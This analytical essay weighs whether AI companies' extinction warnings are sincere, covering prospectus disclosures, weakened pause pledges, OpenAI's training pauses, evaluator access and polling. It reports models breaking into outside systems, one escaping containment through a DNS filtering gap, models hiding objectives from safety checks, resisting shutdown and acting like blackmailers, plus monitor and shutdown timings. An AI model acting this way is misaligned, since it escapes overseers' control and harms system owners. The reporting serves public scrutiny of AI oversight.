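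Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also reports that Hinton worked at Google until 2023. More accurately, Hinton gave up his affiliation to warn people. LeCun is the only one of the three who now has an AI company to promote, and he says he isn't worried. Three people are too few to show a pattern, but if the warnings came from commercial interest, we would expect to hear them from LeCun rather than from Hinton and Bengio.

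As evidence of the executives' earlier views, Alexander cites a 62-page record of a discussion on October 27, 2013. In it, Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, debated the strategy of Yudkowsky's research institute. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so a company's share price can't have been his reason for taking part. His participation shows that he took the risk seriously, but doesn't by itself show how large he thought it was.

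In July 2017, Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they would cooperate instead. So the main idea of *We Must Pace the Frontier* is at least nine years old.

The same year, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition that would eventually work with an international body. According to an account in the *New Yorker* that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

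Hedley's recollection is useful because it describes a private conversation. If OpenAI's leaders had seen talk of catastrophe as a way to raise money, Brockman should have welcomed it. But this is one person's memory of one executive from nine years ago, before the company had a popular product. It also shows that people with quite different priorities ran OpenAI together, so Amodei's sincerity doesn't prove that everything the company published was sincere.

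Altman has been less consistent. Early in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. That June he said that AI would most likely end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023, after ChatGPT had become a success, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". An essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call to slow down.

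Altman may have changed his mind as he learned more, or he may have stressed danger or promise depending on which helped him at the time. His 2015 warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's discussion in 2013, because Altman was close to starting an organisation to make AI safe, and an alarming problem would help him recruit people and donors. But he played down extinction while OpenAI was raising money and growing quickly, which counts against the view that he used warnings of it mainly to attract investors.

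People who left AI companies are better witnesses because they gave something up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he could have lost $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic, by Alexander's estimate. Both decisions were costly signals in the strict sense, even if the two later kept some of the money, because they expected to lose it when they decided.

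Coxon's resignation shows only what he believes, and many colleagues who stayed may believe something else. But he also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was attacking his former employer, and calling its warnings a sham would have helped his attack. His testimony therefore deserves more weight than a similar statement from Anthropic's press office.

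This is good evidence that many of the people who warn about AI mean it, and very good evidence in Amodei's case. It doesn't settle whether their companies also use the warnings for promotion. A gym owner can sincerely believe in exercise and still run a frightening advertisement about heart disease in January to attract members. Similarly, shared worry among researchers doesn't explain why a company published a warning in a particular week or put it in a product announcement.

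Critics are mistaken when they infer a company's motive for a warning from the benefit it brings. A vaccine maker's shares may rise after it warns of an epidemic, even if it didn't issue the warning for that purpose. Internal documents would be much better evidence of intent. A memo comparing drafts of a warning by their effect on sales would strongly support the accusation that the warnings are marketing, while a memo in which sales staff urged the chief executive to stop talking about extinction would count against it.

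### Companies that play the danger down

Most of the largest technology companies have long said the opposite of what Anthropic says. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg replied "more hysterical". In 2018, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of a murderous AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven when a *New Yorker* writer raised such fears with him in 2023.

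Nvidia probably gained more than anyone from the boom that followed ChatGPT, even though its chief executive dismissed the danger of AI. If fear were a good way to sell AI, companies that dismissed the danger gave up an easy advantage. Nvidia's success is better evidence than the sincerity of individuals because it bears directly on whether fear sells AI.

The large companies' silence about danger is still not decisive, since companies can profit from different messages. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and could lose sales if governments restricted AI. Microsoft and Amazon had many other products and didn't need to persuade investors that they mattered. A young company with no other business, which has to explain how it differs from OpenAI, might do better by talking about danger. The silence is therefore evidence against the idea that fear helps AI companies in general, but weaker evidence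 against the idea that it helped Anthropic.

### Whether fear sells

Airlines concluded long ago that mentioning danger doesn't help sell a product. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules for their advertisements. They didn't show mountains, large bodies of water, night flights or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Even the word "safety" reminded customers of danger, so airlines moved it from their advertising to the compulsory briefing on board.

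Pan Am broke this taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino thinks Amodei is falling into a similar trap, since each time he presents Anthropic as the safe company, he implies that AI is unsafe.

The Pan Am story is a poor test of advertising, because the bombing would have damaged the airline whatever its commercials had promised. The wider comparison between airlines and AI companies also has a problem. Passengers are on the aircraft if it crashes, so they don't want a more dangerous one. But a business that buys an AI model to write software doesn't bear most of the risk of a global catastrophe, and it may well want the ability that makes the model dangerous.

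Anthropic uses safety to attract business customers. Amodei has told *Fortune* that this reassures them that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors' models. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, called AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, the company's main selling point "in some ways". But a promise that a model won't leak a bank's records is a normal sales argument, and it could persuade a bank that ignores Amodei's warnings about extinction.

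Among the general public, fear seems more likely to reduce sales than to increase them. Axios cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively, and several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban the technology. Amodei denies that talk of risk caused this negative view. In an August 2026 post, he blamed the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases. Neither he nor Gioino has evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from that of lost jobs or disappointing products. Still, executives who privately worry about public fear are unlikely to be deliberately spreading it among consumers to increase sales.

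Investors weren't put off. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion when it raised money in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May. In November it priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), nearly four times the February figure. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

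Anthropic's business also grew during the nine months in which its warnings grew louder. Its revenue reached nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, about 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Growth that fast would excite investors even if the company had never mentioned extinction. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, raised $75 billion in a share sale in June, CBS News reported, and its filing had well under half as many pages of risk factors as Anthropic's. So a company can raise nearly as much money while listing far fewer risks.

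Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which included the aftermath of *When AI builds itself* and Amodei's September essay. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to disappointing models, a strong competitor and customers' concerns about how Anthropic keeps their data. If he is right, customers were judging the product, and the warnings neither helped nor hurt growth much.

Fear might help companies most with recruitment. A talented researcher who worries about catastrophe may prefer an employer who takes it seriously, and may even accept lower pay. But the same worry led Coxon and Kokotajlo to leave, and without figures on how many people join or leave because of it, nobody can say whether the warnings help recruitment overall.

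### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus offers another test, because the company wrote it for investors, whom the warnings supposedly impress. If fear attracts them, the prospectus should be at least as frightening as Amodei's essays.

Reporters were struck by how frightening Anthropic's prospectus was. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills called the risk factors the wildest in history. Mowshowitz, who has long feared that AI will end in catastrophe, thought the prospectus played the danger down "quite a lot". He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment as a mostly mundane problem. The reporters were comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

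The wording of the passage on existential risk supports his reading. Anthropic reports concerns there that AI may destroy humanity, including some "within our organization", rather than simply asserting that it may. The concerns are particularly about people misusing advanced systems or letting them act with great autonomy. Amodei's personal estimate of 10% to 25% is much blunter.

In the promotional video for investors, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles" in which people solve problems that have gone unsolved for millennia. He added that Anthropic must manage the technology's risks carefully. This conventional pitch with an added caution suggests that he expected hope to persuade more investors to buy shares than fear would.

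Anthropic may have used the softer language to tone down a sincere fear and avoid alarming investors, as Mowshowitz suspects. Or it may exaggerate in public and write more carefully where a false statement could bring a lawsuit. Lawyers would probably prefer "concerns exist" to "we believe" in either case, so the wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other parts of the risk section are hard to read as boasting. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It said that models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A model that finds software flaws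 might impress a buyer, but a model that its maker is losing the ability to inspect is a worse product. By Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's reasoning, these admissions are more credible than warnings that also flatter the company.

Anthropic's account of the break-ins by its models was milder than the one it had given the public. According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and said it found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Its September report had also called the models' behaviour misaligned and reckless. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can pursue its assigned task recklessly, but an investor who read only Mills's summary would be less worried than a reader of the September report.

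OpenAI's publicity can't yet be compared with its filing in this way, because the company submitted its draft confidentially.

Anthropic's warnings and its business plan contrast most sharply on recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors as a main reason for the whole industry to slow down. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic presents the same process as the core of its business plan, says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it, and won't slow down unless they do.

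Amodei's argument about less careful competitors can explain both statements. A company that fears both the race and losing it would tell the public that everyone should slow down and tell investors that it will keep up until they do. A company that called for a slowdown only for publicity could say the same things. The two companies would differ only in what they did when caution began to cost them money.

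## Whether companies act on their own warnings

By the summer of 2026, four AI companies had weakened promises to stop work if their models became too dangerous. But OpenAI twice halted part of its training after its models broke out of test environments, and Anthropic let outside evaluators work in its offices with access much like an employee's.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and protecting the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

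*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping their original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

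The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also report this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores they describe.) The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

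The scores for public information are the most relevant to hype. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial incentive to do. But OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting limitations, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand what the technology can and cannot do.

OpenAI's score doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. A company may be prudent not to publish how it protects its model weights, since a full description would help a thief. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.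 Companies could also earn points for things they would have done without promising anything.

### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) depends more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to June 3, 2026. The experts graded the quality of each company's practices in six areas, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each of 37 indicators. The two assessments have four companies in common:

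| Company | Wang and colleagues: indicators met by end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |

A company can therefore document most of what it promised and still get a mediocre grade from people who judge whether its precautions are good enough. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced systems, and no company got better than a D+ in that category.

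The panel was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, had the idea for the 2023 statement on extinction. Experts who thought the danger remote would probably have given higher grades for existential safety. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

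According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies usually commit companies to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached thresholds for such abilities. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The panel's leanings matter less for this finding, its most important, because anyone can check it by comparing versions of the published policies.

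The same companies were talking more about pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing down in June, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each, as the institute noted, wanted many companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

Anthropic changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version no longer committed it to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

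In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, because the veneer no longer served its interests. She called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She also thought Anthropic's policies had always neglected the harm its chatbot could already do, such as ordinary errors. For instance, people had used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data.

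Khlaaf's account of Anthropic's motive doesn't fit everything the company did at the time. In the same month, it lost its Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its models. A firm that only wanted to show it was open for business would have kept one of the world's largest customers. But that dispute was about how people use AI, so it is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes the risk of losing control of its models.

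It is harder to explain why Anthropic made the promise at all. Dario Amodei was already worried about an arms race between AI companies in 2017, so Anthropic could have foreseen the argument against stopping while rivals continued when it wrote its first framework in 2023. Perhaps the company hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, which would have removed the problem. Whatever the reason, it got credit for the promise for more than two years and withdrew it before keeping it would have hurt its business. Readers have good reason to give less weight to any promise in the new framework that Anthropic can rewrite by itself.

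### Public positions and political spending

In September 2026, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

A month later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to "act urgently", with common rules on transparency and with public institutions that would support independent assessments. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can want one set of rules while opposing a different set in every state, and can support independent assessments without wanting them to be compulsory. But a reader of the October paper alone would not guess that OpenAI had fought audit bills. The Future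 of Life Institute told both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments.

The companies also differ in their links to political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the first large donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI. The fund has campaigned against Bores, which gives him a personal stake in the argument. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI than Anthropic's is about Anthropic.

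Anthropic's spending is at least consistent with its public position. David Sacks would call this an attempt at regulatory capture, and the size of the gift doesn't prove him wrong. But the spending is evidence against the idea that Anthropic calls for regulation in public while paying to prevent it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided one by one which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed these measures on August 18 and said its largest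 planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

In slowing down, OpenAI was partly keeping a promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. The framework also lets the company's leaders reject the advice of its safety group, so they had some discretion to continue.

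The precautions kept Astra off the market only briefly. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic at first suggested that it had no need to pause, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic too had temporarily stopped some advanced training.

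OpenAI's second pause, from September 20 to October 1, was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. The model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools.

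The escape also tested OpenAI's August promise that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run by hand for another two and a half hours.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A person or program still has to give that order, so the September delay could recur if people hesitated.

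OpenAI has not said how much the pauses cost. It wrote in August that its new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later said that pausing had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though other work continued. That is a substantial delay in an industry where Google released four models in just over five weeks.

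The monitoring is an ongoing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not bill customers for this.

A company with no concern about human extinction might still have taken most of these steps. OpenAI's agents had already entered other organisations' systems, the Senate was investigating, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI takes the escape of its models seriously, but weaker evidence that its leaders fear a catastrophe.

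After the September escape, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model and to start a new run with further alignment improvements. This decision is harder to explain as self-protection, because the easiest response would have been to close the gap in the filter and keep training the same model. It suggests that the company was worried about the model's tendencies as well as the gap. However, outsiders don't know how much work OpenAI threw away, and if the run was at an early stage or going badly, the company lost little by abandoning it.

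### Limits on releases and research

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, though how many is hard to estimate. Anthropic gave up two months of wider sales when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but it gained publicity and the goodwill of large software companies. A company that did not believe its own warnings might have made the same choice for those benefits.

In an essay on November 30, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Customers would never notice the restriction, which is meant to keep a new model from immediately improving its successor and to give people time to study it first. Amodei conceded that 14 days is much shorter than the delay of 60 days or more that he discusses elsewhere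 in the essay. Reece, a software developer, thought the restriction would still limit the recursive part of self-improvement.

Anthropic would give something up by keeping the promise, because its newest model is presumably its best research assistant. But a company could easily break such a promise in secret, or technically keep it by declaring early that training had finished.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish information that they used to keep from each other. In November OpenAI released figures on how its models' *pretraining loss* had changed over the years. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Anthropic did the same on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that laboratories rarely share such data. OpenAI had proposed that each company promise not to pass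 agreed levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

These figures would make a poor advertisement, because few members of the public will read them and rivals can learn from them how fast a company is improving. Limits based on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the agreed level while making its models far more capable at that later stage.

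### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had started working with employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, desks and use of internal tools. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

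The terms of publication changed too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, five days after the announcement but under the old rules. They disclosed that they had worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Under the new rules, Anthropic has no veto but can still remove non-public information. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has done so and whether the findings depend on the removed information.

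The reviewers with less access thus published everything they wrote, while those with more access had most of their best evidence redacted. That isn't necessarily worse, since the earlier reviewers had fewer secrets to reveal. But readers of the later assessment must trust Anthropic to remove only what it has good reason to hide.

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic let that criticism be published on November 5, the same month it sold its shares.

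The access cost Anthropic little money, but it exposed trade secrets to outsiders and risked embarrassment. An insincere company might have granted it for favourable publicity before a share sale, and Anthropic had also signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with outside evaluators. But it could probably have got the publicity and met the pledge under the old arrangement, while keeping its veto. Its decision to give up the veto is the best evidence that it wanted more than publicity.

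In September, Sam Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would "do the same", as quoted in Reece's *Pacing the Frontier*. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps this promise by looking at whether it names an evaluator, what terms it agrees to and what the evaluator publishes.

### How audits could make statements checkable

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a more general system nine months before METR's staff moved in. They compared AI with corporate accounts. Investors can't inspect a company's books, but they can rely to some extent on an independent accountant who has.

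Brundage and colleagues propose that independent firms and nonprofits do the checking. A company usually pays its own auditor, who may go easy on it to keep the work. The proposal would therefore require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would set standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Another body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

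Depending on the claim, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, its training process, how the company divides its computing power, and records of the company's decisions. They could also interview staff. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, because a finding about a model can go out of date within days.

The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. The company could correct factual mistakes but not influence the conclusions. A regulator with the full text could judge whether a redaction protected a real secret or only spared the company embarrassment, which readers of METR's assessment cannot do.

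To check Amodei's 14-day promise, for example, an auditor would first need the date training ended and a rule for deciding what counts as the end. She would then search the logs for research jobs that used the new model in the following two weeks, and ask engineers whether anyone had used it in ways the logs don't record. The evidence could stay private, since the public would need only her conclusion.

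Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an audit takes on trust. At the first level, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole, and the paper recommends this level as the near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the methods for the third and fourth do not exist yet.

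Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would gain work and influence if governments or companies adopted the plan. A good audit also requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Audits would help most with checking statements about the present, such as whether a safeguard works or how often a model has escaped. No auditor can confirm Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. But an auditor who could read internal records and question staff might find out whether a company's leaders describe the danger to each other the same way they do in public.

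## What surveys show about belief and trust

In a September 2026 Politico poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the leaders make such statements as marketing, to make AI products appear more powerful or important. These answers are guesses, because no audit has yet compared what AI executives tell each other about the danger with what they tell the public.

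The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between September 13 and 15, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll measured whether people thought the warnings were sincere and whether they thought the danger was real. About two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

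### Sincere or marketing

Landymore (2026) wrote in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that "only 26 percent" of Americans thought the warnings were a marketing stunt, and called these sceptics "a loud minority". The other 74% did not necessarily all think the warnings were sincere. If about half of the sample did, roughly a quarter gave neither answer, and about a third of those who took a side chose marketing (26 ÷ 76 ≈ 34%).

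Respondents must also choose between two explanations that can both be true. Someone who agrees with Serazio, and thinks both that Dario Amodei fears extinction and that Anthropic profits when he says so, would find neither answer quite right.

Two other questions from that month suggest how much a middle option can affect the results. Politico asked whether AI was "good enough" and companies should pause its development to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because advanced AI could bring great benefits. 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The polls differed in wording and sample, but it looks as if many people who would choose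 a pause over full speed would prefer something milder. An answer such as "they believe it, and it also helps them sell" might have drawn people from both sides of the marketing question.

Some evidence suggests that such an answer would be popular. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults about AI companies' motives one at a time, so they could say yes to several. Of these adults, 78% said the companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 71% said they were doing it to make scientific and medical advances. Those shares add up to 149%, so at least 49% of respondents must have credited the companies with both a selfish motive and a generous one. The question was about why companies promote AI, though, not why they warn about it.

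People also brought up motives in open-ended interviews that an AI program conducted for YouGov, where 32% of Americans discussed corporate responsibility. That theme included profit motives, transparency, and the need for companies to explain what their systems can and can't do, so it is too broad to show how many of them had warnings about danger in mind.

The figures support a weaker conclusion than Landymore's, which was that the public is, by and large, "buying what AI leaders are saying". Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk: 17% thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. If about 50% thought the leaders sincere, then at least 13% of Americans see the danger without having said that the leaders believe in it. These people aren't simply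 taking an executive's word for it, and may have got the idea from academics, news of the summer's break-ins, or films.

The overall percentages don't show how the people who answered "marketing" rate the risk. The 63% who saw a risk and the 26% who suspected marketing add up to 89%, so the two groups could be entirely separate. Everyone who suspected marketing could also have seen a moderate risk or worse, since critics such as Jones hold both views.

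These survey results don't show whether the warnings are accurate. When Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo reported the poll, he cautioned that majority opinion is not a good proxy for reality on a question like this.

### Concern without trust

In a Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Critics who worry about exaggeration often assume that such distrust will lead people to stop listening to the companies.

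Many people must have given both answers. If 73 people in a room of 100 are concerned, 27 are not. Even if all 27 of them are among the 74 who distrust the leaders, 47 distrustful people are left over, and they must be concerned:

73 + 74 − 100 = 47

So at least 47% of American adults, give or take a point for rounding, are concerned about human survival and also distrust the people who run the AI companies. This figure is subject to sampling error, as are the two it comes from. The share would be about 54% if the two opinions were unrelated, and it could be as high as 73%.

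At least 47% of the country is concerned about AI despite distrusting the leaders of AI companies. Since 74% distrust those leaders, at least 64% of the people who distrust them are concerned (47 ÷ 74).

Distrust could still weaken the message. The published totals are compatible with two extremes. In one, only 64% of the distrustful are concerned while everyone else is, so distrust goes with much less concern. In the other, nearly all the distrustful are concerned and almost nobody else is. Only a breakdown of concern by level of trust would show which is closer to the truth.

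Distrust may sometimes increase concern. A passenger who thinks the pilot is drunk has more reason to fear a crash. Similarly, someone who believes that AI is powerful and that its makers are reckless or greedy has two reasons to worry, while someone who trusts the makers has only one. In the theory of warnings, distrust makes a statement less informative, but AI companies also control the hazard they are warning about.

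The overlap shrinks if one counts only strong answers. Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned and 45% had no trust at all in the leaders. These groups may not overlap at all, since they add up to only 83%. At least 12% were very concerned and had little or no trust in the leaders. Being "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival is also a low bar, since a person could give that answer while thinking the chance was one in a hundred.

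In the same sample, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. At least 60% must therefore both distrust the leaders and want independent standards. This combination is sensible, because independent checks give people who distrust the leaders an alternative to either believing or ignoring them.

Some people who want standards have risks other than extinction in mind. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing it on their own. Someone who considers talk of runaway machines pure hype could still want rules against fraud or cyberattacks.

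Most of Americans' distrust of AI companies predates the warnings of September 2026 by at least ten months. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) asked 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 whether they trusted the companies developing AI to prioritise safety adequately, and 12% did, 70% didn't and 19% weren't sure. The figure isn't strictly comparable with the 74%, because Demand Progress is an advocacy group that wants to restrain the technology industry and likely voters differ from adults in general.

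### What the question asks

Reported levels of trust depend heavily on whom the pollster names. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March, 47% trusted "technology companies" at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, about twice the 24% who had at least some trust in AI company leaders in September. People may think of their phones and email when asked about "technology companies", and of a few billionaires when asked about "leaders of AI companies". Some of the gap could also be a real fall in trust, because the models' break-ins happened between March and September.

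Fear of extinction varies even more with the question:

| Poll | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
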